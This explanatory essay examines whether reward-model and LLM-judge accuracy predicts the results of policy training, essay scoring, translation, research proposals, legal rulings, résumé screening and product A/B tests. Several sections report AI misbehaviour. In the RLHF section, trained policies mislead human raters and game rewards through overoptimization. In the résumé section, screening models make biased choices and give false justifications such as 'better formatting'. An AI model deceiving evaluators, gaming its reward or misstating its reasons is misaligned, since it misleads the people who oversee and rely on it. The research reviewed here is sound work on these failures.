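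Those three came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy came from Tulu. *RewardBench 2* concludes that a reward model for PPO should share the policy's lineage, and advises developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than download the model. There were only five mismatched models, and two of them differed from the successful ones in their training prompts, not their base model. But the gap remained when the researchers repeated the PPO runs for the mismatched models with another setting.

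Among the nine matched reward models, benchmark scores differed by 19 points and PPO results by 1.2, with no clear relationship between the two. Further accuracy may not matter for this kind of training once a reward model is good enough, or the nine tasks may be too coarse to show the improvement.

The 17 runs also provide an independent test of the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. Its accuracy on human votes correlates about −.29 with the PPO results of the same 14 reward models. This doesn't contradict the .71 from the original experiment, because the algorithm and the outcome both differ. DPO used each reward model only to pick favourites from 16 stored answers, which is close to best-of-n selection, so DPO results may not apply to PPO.

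### Accurate scores that barely differ

Accuracy can fail to predict how well a reward model trains a policy with PPO and similar algorithms, partly because it measures only whether the better answer scores higher, not by how much. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly.

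Two answers are enough to see why. Suppose the policy writes answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, and the reward model scores them r(A) and r(B). The expected score is p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B). Policy-gradient training follows the slope of this quantity. If we describe the policy by the log-odds of writing A, the slope is

p(1 − p) × (r(A) − r(B)).

When p is one half and the scores are 1 and 0, the slope is .25. If the scores are .51 and .50, the order is the same but the slope is .0025, so the policy initially improves a hundred times more slowly.

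For longer lists of answers, the relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. Multiplying every score by ten would increase the variance without adding information, so the researchers put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

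In their main experiment, the researchers used ArmoRM as the true measure of quality and Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, as the policy. They trained five ordinary reward models and built a sixth that ranked answers perfectly but scored them close together. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated .83 with the gain in true quality across the six models, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated −.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, .94. These correlations make accuracy look less useful than it is, because the researchers designed the sixth model to be accurate but train the policy slowly. Still, that model trained the policy more slowly than less accurate ones, as the theorem predicts.

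For the first couple of passes, training against an imperfect reward model raised true quality faster than training against the true measure. The true measure had a reward variance of .26 on this policy's answers, compared with .31 to .63 for the five ordinary models. The advantage disappeared in longer training, as true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could decline.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that separates a weak policy's answers well may give nearly the same score to everything a strong policy writes. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model changed from one policy to another. Training with the reward model that produced the highest variance for every policy raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate, and true quality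 did not rise accordingly. A ranking of reward models therefore needs to name the policy, just as a claim that a judge is "validated" needs to state the use. This doesn't apply to best-of-n selection, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however small the differences between its scores.

### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some wrong scores speed up training. In the simplest version of their theory, training pushes an answer by the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score.

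Shang and colleagues prove that a policy trained with correct scores can stay near a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer 30 percent of the time, an excellent one 1 percent of the time and bad ones otherwise, and that the true scores are .5, 1 and 0. The average score is .16. The push toward each answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the average, which is .30 × .34 = .102 for the mediocre answer and .01 × .84 = .0084 for the excellent one. The first push is about twelve times as strong. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to .01 and only the excellent answer gets a positive push.

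Other scoring errors hardly matter, either because the policy almost never writes the answer or because the score is below the policy's average and the answer isn't one of the best. Ordinary accuracy counts all these errors equally, so Shang and colleagues propose a version that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the inferior answers all score below the policy's average. This version usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but still not well.

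### Overoptimization

Long training creates a different problem, because the policy increasingly writes answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops. They used a large reward model as the true, or "gold", measure, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the gain in gold score followed the curve

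gain = d × (α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed d × (α − β log d). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n selection, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

With invented constants of α = 1 and β = .25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which means choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from 16 answers gives a gain of .90. Choosing from 22,000 lowers it to .75, so the extra computing makes the answers worse.

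Random error alone would not produce such a fall. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions, as Wen and colleagues assume in their analysis. An answer that scores x points above average is then, on average, really s × x points better, where

s = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)).

When a reward model is 60 percent accurate, a tenth of any lead in score reflects a real difference in quality. The share is half at 75 percent accuracy and nine tenths at 90 percent. However small this share is, a higher score still means a better answer on average, so quality keeps rising with score, if slowly, unless errors become more common at high scores.

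Wen and colleagues ran a simulation in which one reward model served as the true measure of quality and they optimised against imperfect copies of it. With one reward model as the true measure, quality hardly fell however hard they optimised. With another, it fell for nearly all the copies, including some about as accurate as copies of the first. They therefore could not use accuracy to decide when to stop optimising.

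The decline also occurs when the outcome is whether an answer is correct. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose among up to 32 answers to problems in five subjects. When choosing among answers by Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the InternLM2 7B reward model picked a correct one 56.5 percent of the time with the number of answers that worked best for each subject, but only 46.2 percent of the time with all 32. Athene 70B's accuracy fell much less, from 63.3 to 60.5 percent. Before any training, a developer whose tasks have checkable answers can plot a reward model's accuracy against the number of answers it chooses from.

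### Training that raises approval but not correctness

If the outcome is people's approval, overoptimization can go unnoticed, because the policy may learn to write wrong answers that people accept. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training raised approval but not correctness. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

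In an invented example, a policy gives 100 answers before training and 100 after, and 50 are right each time. Before training, raters accept 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, an approval rate of 65 percent. After training, they accept 45 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, which raises approval to 75 percent. An experimenter who recorded only approval would report a better policy, although its accuracy had not changed.

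This can happen without anyone intending it. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, and if raters miss a certain kind of mistake, a reward model trained on their verdicts will probably fail to penalize it. The raters had little time and might have caught more errors with more time or better tools. Chatbot Arena users have no such time limit, but they don't have to check an answer before voting. The votes Frick and colleagues collected therefore show which policies people preferred, but not whether those policies were right more often.

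### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments mostly confirm that a reward model's accuracy on a general benchmark only weakly predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. Shang and colleagues trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, using a policy-gradient method and a simulated true measure of quality. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in quality stayed below .4, even with their improved metric, and was sometimes negative. *R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The models' accuracy on three benchmarks correlated at .22 to .38 with the performance of the policies trained with them.

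Range restriction probably explains some of the *R-Align* result, because the reward models' accuracies on one of the benchmarks all fell between about 73 and 76 percent. On that benchmark, the study's own metric, designed to discount verdicts that are right for the wrong reasons, correlated .95 with policy performance. However, the analysis included the researchers' own reward models. If their method both raised scores on the metric and improved the policies, those models alone could produce much of the correlation.

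A benchmark predicts training results better when it tests what the policy will have to do. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of 17 reward models. An existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 percent of the variance in the results, while the study's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60 percent, a correlation above .77. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts was markedly more informative than accuracy on RewardBench 2. However, each new benchmark has performed best in the experiment that introduced it. The benchmark by Frick and colleagues did much worse on another team's PPO runs, and the newer benchmarks may also do much worse in other teams' experiments.

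*RoboReward* (2026) provides a counterexample from robotics. It reports a strong positive correlation between the accuracy of reward models that score a robot's behavior and how well the robot learns. It measures accuracy by the average distance between the predicted and correct rewards, so a reward model that gives nearly the same score to everything would do badly. The relationship may be stronger partly for that reason, and partly because a robot's success or failure is easier to establish than the quality of a chatbot's answer.

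Many developers now reward a policy for each item it satisfies on a rubric, a written list of requirements. An experiment by Shang and colleagues suggests one way this could go wrong. They trained a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one, while giving a point only for following both could teach it both. Every half point was correct, so a judge that agreed perfectly with people about each item would not have prevented this failure. In some other cases, partial credit worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

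Frick and colleagues, Wen and colleagues and *RewardBench 2* all trained policies with 8 billion parameters, and Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues trained smaller ones. The leading models are far larger, so the correlations may differ for them. The argument about reward variance and the shortage of data don't depend on model size. To narrow the interval around a correlation of .50 to between .31 and .65, a team would need about 75 training runs. If each run took as many processor-hours as a PPO run in *RewardBench 2*, the total would be about 57,600, more than the researchers used for that entire project.

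## Judgments compared with results that later became known

A team can test an evaluator on cases whose results are already recorded by checking whether its judgments of quality predicted those results. This costs much less than training a policy with each of 75 reward models, which few teams can afford. The judgments don't affect the cases, so the team can test any number of evaluators on the same records. Researchers have done this with student essays, translations, research proposals and legal analyses. Some of these studies used human judges, and they show how much agreement with human judges would help an AI judge predict results.

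### Essay scores and coursework

The oldest studies concern e-rater, an essay-scoring program from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs university admissions tests. The program extracted 50 to 60 features from an essay, such as subordinate clauses, phrases like "in summary" and vocabulary typical of good answers. A regression then kept the 8 to 12 that best predicted human readers' scores. Like a reward model, e-rater was trained only on people's opinions of the text.

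Most early research on essay-scoring programs measured how well their scores agreed with those of human readers. In *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000) objected that readers and program might both reward something irrelevant to good writing, such as length. They therefore compared both sets of scores with evidence from outside the test. About 900 prospective graduate students had each written two test essays, handed in two pieces of college coursework and reported their grades.

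| Evidence of writing skill | One reader | Two readers | e-rater | One reader plus e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, graded by trained essay readers | .31 | .38 | .24 | .33 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | .29 | .34 | .27 | .33 |
| The same coursework, graded by professors | .13 | .16 | .12 | .15 |
| Writing accomplishments, such as publications | .06 | .07 | .09 | .08 |

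E-rater predicted course grades almost as well as one reader did, and replacing the second reader with it lowered the correlation only from .34 to .33. For the coursework that trained readers had graded, the same replacement lowered the correlation from .38 to .33.

In this case, agreement with human readers was a fair guide to validity. E-rater's scores correlated .74 with those of the two readers, whose scores correlated .34 with course grades. Given those two figures, e-rater's own correlation with grades could have been anywhere from −.38 to .88. If e-rater had predicted grades only through what it shared with the readers, the correlation would have been .74 × .34 = .25, and it was actually .27. E-rater's scores therefore added almost nothing to the readers' scores as a predictor of grades.

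The readers who scored the test beat the program by .14 when trained essay readers graded the coursework, but by .04, which is not statistically significant, when professors graded the same work. The trained readers may share tastes with the people who scored the test, which would inflate the test readers' lead. But professors in different courses mark to different standards, and this noise would shrink any real lead.

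All these correlations would probably be higher with better criteria. The two pieces of coursework had a combined reliability of only .57, and correcting for this would raise the readers' correlation from .38 to .50 and e-rater's from .24 to .32. The students also reported their own grades. Because the coursework came before the test, the study shows whether scores match existing skill, not whether they predict later success. E-rater was trained on only 101 to 149 essays per question, instead of the usual 250 or more. Powers and colleagues suggest that e-rater would have done better if they had rescaled its scores to vary as much as the readers' did, but simple linear rescaling doesn't change a correlation.

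A scoring program can also predict an outside measure better than human scorers do. Powers and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Landauer and others in which a program scored essays by analysing their word use. The program's scores correlated .81 with a short test of the writers' knowledge of the topic, compared with .70 for human scores. Sara Cushing Weigle later compared e-rater and human scores on TOEFL, a test of English for international students, with students' self-assessments, their instructors' assessments and other samples of their writing. She found "moderate but consistent" correlations for both kinds of score, according to ScienceGate's index page *Graduate Record Exam-Educational Testing Service*.

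Such correlations depend greatly on how closely the criterion matches the skill tested. ETS's *Validity Evidence Supporting the Interpretation and Use of TOEFL iBT Scores* reports two for the speaking section of TOEFL, which some universities use to screen foreign teaching assistants. Speaking scores correlated .78 with performance in a simulated lesson that examiners marked only for language. In real classes, where examiners also marked lecturing skill and awareness of American classroom culture, the correlation was .44, though with only 23 people. The lower figure doesn't show a fault in the test, which measures only English, but it matters to a university that wants good teachers.

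### Translations that broke a later task

Developers of translation software also rely on automatic metrics, some of which were trained on human ratings. Researchers usually check these metrics against more human ratings. For example, in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) tested how well metrics rank pairs of translation systems, using 2.3 million human judgments of 4,380 systems as the gold standard.

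In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022) tested whether a metric could detect when a translation would make another program fail. In one example, a Chinese user asks whether there is any good Jamaican food in Cambridge. The translation reads "Does Cambridge have a good meal in Jamaica?", so a search program looks for restaurants in Jamaica.

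The study used three tasks: turning questions about flights into database queries, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and tracking what a customer wants during a conversation. Each task had a program that worked in English and the same test items in several languages, for a total of 39 language pairs. The study kept only items that the program handled correctly in the original English, then gave it English machine translations of the other versions, so any failure had to come from the translation. It then set a pass mark for each of nine metrics and correlated the pass-or-fail results with success on the task.

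| Metric | Flight queries | Answers in a passage | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF (counts matching strings of characters) | .23 | .13 | .07 |
| COMET-DA (trained on human ratings from 0 to 100) | .23 | .14 | .24 |
| COMET-MQM (trained further on errors marked by professional translators) | .13 | .03 | .20 |
| UniTE (trained on human ratings) | .23 | .01 | .26 |

Training on human ratings clearly helped with conversations, but on the other two tasks the best metric trained this way did no better than counting matching characters. COMET-MQM, which was trained on more expensive ratings, did worse than COMET-DA on all three tasks. A vote among the three best metrics for each task improved the results little or not at all, which suggests that the metrics make similar mistakes.

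Moghe and colleagues call all these correlations negligible, which seems too harsh. Suppose that half of a set of translations cause a failure and that a metric rejects half of the set. If the correlation between rejection and failure were .25, 62.5 percent of the rejected translations would cause a failure, compared with 37.5 percent of those that passed. The metric would help a company decide which translations to redo, although it would still pass many bad ones.

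The study's main weakness is that its criterion reflects the later program as well as the translation. The program may fail on a correct translation because the wording is unusual, which no metric should be expected to predict. It may also succeed despite an ugly translation, because a database query needs only the right cities and dates. A person rating that translation would mark it down, and would be right to do so if it were meant for a human reader. The metrics also predate today's LLM judges, which might detect that the translation has turned "Jamaican", which describes the food, into a place.

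### Research proposals before and after the work

Judging a proposal means predicting whether the idea will work. In an earlier study, language technology researchers rated proposals without knowing which came from human experts and which from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they scored the AI's proposals higher. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had 43 of the ideas carried out, 19 from the human experts and 24 from the AI.

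Forty-three researchers each received a randomly selected idea from topics they had chosen and spent an average of 103 hours on it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each then wrote a four-page paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers. All scores run from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
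|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, which erased the AI's lead. The AI's ideas finished behind, but when each idea is counted once, the difference is small enough to be chance. Because the researchers assigned ideas at random instead of picking the highest-scoring proposals, the fall can't be explained by selecting ideas whose first scores were high by luck.

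The ratings of proposals also failed to predict which ideas would do best among the AI ideas or among the human ideas. The correlation between predicted and actual effectiveness was .17 for AI ideas and .02 for human ideas. Across all four measures and both groups, correlations ranged from −.32 to .21. These figures are very uncertain. With 24 ideas, a correlation of .17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.25 to .54, so the ratings may have some validity that a study of this size could not detect.

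The reviewers' comments suggest why the AI's proposals looked better than they were. Some reviewers of proposals assumed the method would work, and one wrote that the idea would deserve publication if the experiments were successful. Reviewers of finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that almost no reviewer of the proposals had raised. In six cases, the AI had proposed a study with human participants that proved too expensive, so the researcher used automatic scoring instead. One of these proposals had been praised for its plan to recruit native speakers, but a reviewer of the finished project complained that an LLM judge had replaced them. Leaving out all six cases did not change the conclusions.

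The later scores are still opinions. Reviewers scored effectiveness after reading the experimental results, so that score is tied to evidence, but the scores for novelty and excitement depend on taste. Improvement over existing methods, measured the same way for every project, would have been a more objective criterion. People also spent less time on the AI's ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113, which could have lowered those ideas' scores a little. However, reviewers rated code quality equally for both groups, so careless work is unlikely to explain the difference.

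No AI judge took part in this comparison, but one that matched the experts' scores exactly would have put the AI's ideas more than a point ahead on effectiveness, a lead that the finished projects did not support. Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the results of past research instead. Such a model would learn from what happened when people tried an idea, which reviewers cannot know when they score a proposal.

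### Legal reasoning and the court's ruling

A court ruling is a result that the evaluator cannot influence. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model had to analyse each case and predict whether the court had found a violation. They tested three sets of instructions, one of which included an expert's description of the court's four-step test: whether the state interfered with free expression, and whether that interference was allowed by law, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society.

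Three senior law students scored each analysis from 1 to 5 on how fully it covered these steps. Across 60 analyses of 22 cases, their scores correlated .08 with whether the prediction matched the ruling. Analyses with correct predictions averaged 4.27, and those with wrong predictions averaged 4.20. The expert's instructions raised the average score from 3.95 to 4.45, but the model predicted one fewer case correctly with them.

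These data could not have revealed much of a relationship. The court found a violation in 77 percent of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have been as accurate as the model was under two of the three sets of instructions. The model made only four or five wrong predictions under each set, almost all on the same cases. Most of the students' scores were 4 or 5, and students agreed with each other barely more than they would have by chance (.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even if the 60 analyses were independent, the correlation could be anywhere from about −.18 to .33. The students had also read the court's reasoning before scoring, which would more likely have raised the correlation than lowered it.

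Raina and colleagues argue that legal reasoning should not be judged by the accuracy of its predictions. A sound analysis can reach a different result from the court's because the case is close or because the court had more information. In one case, for example, the court accepted that a restriction on printed material sent to a Turkish prisoner was lawful, partly because neither side disputed it. The model had not received the parties' arguments, so it lacked this information.

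The argument is convincing for a single case but less convincing for many. If analyses that weigh the facts well are no more likely to match the court's rulings than analyses that weigh them badly, it is hard to see how the better analyses describe the way the court applies the law. The students, however, scored how fully each analysis covered the four steps. An analysis could discuss all four at length, strike the wrong balance at the last one and still score well, so there is little reason to expect these scores to predict rulings.

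The missing correlation therefore matters for some uses and not others. A clerk checking that a draft covers every step of the legal test can use a coverage score even if it doesn't predict the outcome. A lawyer advising a client on whether to bring a case needs to know who will win, and should not take a thorough analysis as evidence that its prediction is right. A better test for the lawyer would use equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so that always giving the same answer would score only 50 percent.

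Three LLM judges scored the same analyses, but the .08 figure uses only the students' scores. The LLM judges agreed with each other more (.41) than the students did, and their scores correlated only .16 to .33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges are reliable but not valid. That may be right, but when human raters agree so little, even an excellent judge's scores could not correlate highly with theirs. Comparing the LLM judges' scores with the rulings would be more informative.

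### Choosing between job applicants

Many employers now use language models to sort job applications. Researchers have checked the models' choices against recruiters' ratings or an employer's past hires, but both reflect any mistakes the recruiters made. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues) avoids this problem by constructing pairs of résumés so that one candidate is better.

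The study used 186 real job advertisements. For each one, a language model wrote a résumé that met every requirement, then made a weaker version by removing one to three requirements or a stronger version by adding one to three of the advertisement's preferred qualifications. Nine models compared the résumés in each pair and could choose one or decline to choose.

When the candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5 chose the better one in 83 to 90 percent of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. With three differences, it did so in 98 to 99 percent. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so in 44 to 50 percent of pairs with one difference, but it rarely chose the weaker candidate, because 94 percent of its errors were refusals to choose. On real résumés from an online forum, altered in the same way, the models' success rates were 9 percentage points lower on average.

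The researchers also made pairs of equally qualified candidates, where the right response was to decline to choose. When the résumés signalled the candidates' race or gender, most models chose someone in more than a tenth of these pairs, and sometimes gave a false reason such as "better formatting". With explicit signals, such as membership of a professional association for one group, the models wrongly favoured white men in 14 percent of cases and other groups in 24 percent on average.

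Castleman and colleagues call their main measure criterion validity, but their study did not measure anyone's job performance. The correct answer comes from the job advertisement, so the test measures whether a model detects a listed qualification, much as the edited scientific claims tested whether a judge detected a missing "may". A good screening tool must be able to do this. But if the employer lists a degree that makes no difference to the work, a model that always ranks the candidate with the degree higher will score perfectly without finding better workers.

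To find out whether the preferred candidates perform better on the job, an employer would have to hire some applicants regardless of their scores and measure their work later, as the Army Air Force did with its trainee pilots. Validating an AI system that scores recorded interviews requires the same test.

### When the judge may already know the result

An old case has a definite result, but that result may be in a language model's training data. Suppose an AI evaluator predicts 100 past rulings, half of which found a violation. If it has memorized 40 of the results and guesses the rest, it will be right about 70 times. A team could easily mistake this for legal skill, even though the same evaluator would be right only about half the time on new cases.

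Raina and colleagues found in early tests that models had memorised well-known cases, so they used only judgments published since April 2025. But GPT-5.4's training data extend to the end of August 2025, so they could include about half of the cases. Using only later cases would leave very few. Testing an older model would allow more unseen cases, but the results would be weaker evidence about current models.

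The text of a case can also reveal the ruling to a model that has never seen it. GPT-5.4 received the court's own summary of the facts, which the court wrote as part of the judgment after hearing both sides. The instructions also listed the earlier cases that the court had cited in its reasoning. Both the summary and the list could hint at the ruling, even though the researchers had removed the ruling itself.

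Published studies lose their value as tests when an LLM judge has been trained on their results. Si and colleagues have released their data, and several of the researchers who carried out the ideas have turned their projects into papers, so the training data of newer judges may include the results. A company's private records are safer if the model's developer has not trained on them.

Cases with known results are also rarely typical. The European Court of Human Rights screens out the weakest complaints before ruling on the rest. The research ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, because these could be tried within three months. An AI evaluator might do better on a wider range of proposals, because some would be plainly hopeless, or worse on experiments that take years.

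The people who produced old cases were not trying to get a high score from the AI evaluator. The students whose essays e-rater scored, for example, had written them for an earlier study. Powers and colleagues warn that coaching and other attempts to trick the program might become more effective if a testing company used one scoring formula for every question. If students learned to add "in conclusion" and more subordinate clauses, the correlation between e-rater's scores and course grades could fall, and a test on the old essays would not detect the drop.

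A team can ensure that a judge isn't relying on remembered or leaked results by saving its scores for cases that are still open, such as complaints waiting for a ruling or research projects that have just begun. The team then has to wait for the results. If it also decides beforehand which cases will count and how it will measure success, it can't later choose the cases or measures that make the judge look good.

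## Judge scores and user behaviour in deployed products

A company with millions of users can see within days how they react to new outputs. It can compare a judge's scores with those reactions by correlating the two across outputs already in use, by running a single A/B test of a version the judge scored higher, or by checking whether the scores predicted the results of many A/B tests.

| Design | One data point about the judge | What a good result supports |
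|---|---|---|
| Correlation across outputs | One output | Users respond better to outputs with higher scores, for whatever reason |
| One A/B test | The whole test | The chosen version is better, and the judge was right once |
| Many A/B tests | One test | The judge can predict which changes will help, if they resemble the changes tested |

### Several descriptions of one show

Netflix members see a short synopsis of each show, and most shows have several versions of the synopsis. Netflix (2026) describes an LLM judge that gives each synopsis a pass or a fail on tone, clarity, precision and factual accuracy. The company uses the judge to find poor synopses weeks or months before a show appears.

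Netflix first checked the judge against its creative writers. Three writers each labelled about 1,000 synopses, but they often disagreed. Eight rounds of discussion, of about 50 synopses each, raised their agreement to around 80 percent. For a final set of about 600 synopses, a language model combined the writers' scores into one label, and the writers reviewed the cases with substantial disagreement. The judge matched these labels at least 85 percent of the time. This figure may slightly overstate how well the judge matches the writers, because a language model helped produce the labels.

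The company then compared the scores with how often members who see a synopsis start watching the show, and how often they start but soon stop. Earlier A/B tests had shown that both rates work as short-term surrogates for whether members keep their subscriptions.

Netflix compared synopses of the same show, much as Landesberg compared answers to the same prompt. In a comparison across shows, scores would correlate with viewing if writers took more care over famous shows, even if members ignored the synopses. Comparing synopses of the same show also matches how writers use the judge, which is to improve a given show's synopsis.

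At Netflix, higher judge scores were associated with more starts and fewer early exits. Of the four qualities scored, precision and clarity best predicted members' behaviour, which the team could not have learned from the judge's agreement with writers. Much of the tuning Netflix describes was for tone, where letting the judge reason at length before summarising raised its accuracy from 86.55 to 87.85 percent.

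A score that combined all four qualities also predicted behaviour. Netflix says it combined them to get the most signal from the behavioural data. If Netflix chose the weights using the same shows it tested the score on, the result probably overstates how well the score predicts behaviour, as the pilot result did in the matchmaking study.

Netflix can estimate the effect of showing one synopsis instead of another, but it acknowledges that its experiments did not cleanly vary the judge's scores. For example, a more precise synopsis may also be more likely to name a well-known actor, and the name may attract members more than the precision does. To separate these effects, writers could correct only the fault that the judge found, and Netflix could show members the old or new version at random.

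### A test of explanations, not of the judge

Netflix also uses LLM judges on the short messages that tell members why it recommends a title, for example that a holiday romance resembles one they have watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes three judges, one for each requirement for messages. If a message fails, the system sends the judge's reason back to the model that wrote it, which can try again up to three times. The system drops any message that still fails. More than 75 percent of messages passed within this limit.

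The company ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of mobile app users, comparing these explanations with no explanation. The explanations increased viewing of titles that members had not watched before by 0.2 percent, and sessions in which a member found something to play by 0.3 percent. Both increases were statistically significant.

The test shows that the explanations probably helped, but it doesn't show whether the judges contributed, because Netflix didn't show a third group the unfiltered first drafts. If sessions with a play had also risen by 0.3 percent in such a group, the judges would have added nothing, whereas a fall of 0.2 percent would have meant that filtering turned a harmful feature into a useful one. The published result is compatible with either. It also doesn't compare explanations with higher and lower scores, since members saw only explanations that had passed.

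Kong and colleagues write that they ran the test because close alignment with human raters is necessary but not sufficient for explanations to benefit users. They did not test whether it is necessary. A direct test of that would show some members the filtered messages and others the first drafts, with offensive drafts removed from both. Many messages would be the same in the two groups, so the difference would probably be even smaller than 0.3 percent and hard to detect.

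The researchers also say they report only the measures they considered most relevant to discovery. The risk of a chance result depends on how many measures they examined, as it does with the many metrics that Frick and colleagues tried.

The judges' agreement with raters stayed within the target range in every weekly check during the test. But the people who reviewed about 300 explanations each week kept finding some that met every requirement and were still confusing or oddly framed. Raters and judges used the same guidelines, so faults the guidelines didn't cover did not show up as disagreements.

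### One correct prediction at Amazon

Amazon's test provides evidence about a judge's preference. Liu, Regulagedda and colleagues (2026), in *SAER*, had Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet compare two ways of recommending beauty and personal care products. One recommends items that other customers often bought together, and the other recommends items with similar descriptions. The judge saw six months of each customer's purchases and their recent searches and clicks. It compared the two lists for 200 customers, once in each order, and the researchers recorded a tie if its verdict changed.

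| | Bought together | Similar descriptions | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's preference | 51.5% | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| Preference shared by two human reviewers | 26.0% | 16.0% | 58.0% |
| Click rate in the A/B test | 0.619% | 0.523% | |

The A/B test ran for four weeks and covered more than ten million impressions. The method the judge preferred performed 18 percent better, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

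The ten million impressions give certainty about the two recommendation methods, but they amount to only one data point about the judge, and a judge choosing at random would have had a 50% chance of picking the winner. Liu and colleagues warn that a single observation "cannot establish a general predictive relationship". They add that the judge and the customers may have preferred the same method for different reasons. The judge read only text, so it may have rewarded useful combinations of products, such as a heat-protection spray for someone who had bought a curling iron, while customers responded to familiar brands or varied pictures.

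The human reviewers, experienced developers of recommendation systems, favoured the same method. The case for using the judge therefore rests partly on time and cost, which were about 30 minutes and $28. The judge was also more consistent than the reviewers, who chose the same option for only 44.5 percent of customers (kappa = .13).

To find out how often the judge is right, Amazon would need to repeat the test. If the judge picked the winner in 15 of 20 tests, guessing would be an unlikely explanation, because it would do that well only about 2 percent of the time. The tests should also include closer comparisons, because developers more often have to choose between two settings of the same method than between two methods as different as these.

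The company could use the test it has already run to check the judge's individual verdicts. The judge scored the losing method higher for a third of customers. If those verdicts predict clicks, the losing method should have done better relative to the winning one among those customers than among the rest. The check would need far more than 200 customers, since only about one impression in 175 led to a click.

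### Ten versions of a support agent

The bank Nubank has published the closest thing to a record of many tests. Gupta and colleagues compared an older baseline with ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. For each version, they set the change in the judges' average failure rate beside the change in a survey score. The survey asks customers, right after the conversation, how likely they are to recommend the service.

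Customers were more satisfied with versions that failed the judges less often. The two best versions, 8 and 10, cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the survey score by 37 points. Version 6 barely changed either measure. The share of requests settled without a human followed the same pattern and rose by 29 points, so the agent probably did not improve its survey score by passing difficult customers to staff.

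Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. With only ten versions, any estimate would be imprecise. An observed correlation of .80, for example, would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about .34 to .95.

The versions also differed in much more than wording. The baseline could only search help articles or transfer the customer to a human. Later versions could look up a delivery, detect a customer's frustration and order a replacement card. These new abilities would raise both the judges' scores and customers' satisfaction. The record therefore shows that the judges could recognise large improvements, but it is little evidence of whether they could identify the better of two sets of instructions for the same agent. Schultzberg described this problem with pooling different kinds of change.

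The bank used the judges' scores to discard weak versions before any customer saw them, so it has no outcome data for those versions. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* also recommends using judges to discard unpromising candidates and experiments to measure how users respond to the rest. It predicts that a larger share of the remaining experiments will succeed.

In one comparison at Nubank, a version built on GPT-5 failed less often than one built on GPT-4.1 on every measure the judges scored except conciseness, where it did worse because its answers were longer. It still did better with customers. A team that required an improvement from every judge would have rejected it. Customers may not have minded the longer answers, or the other improvements may have outweighed them.

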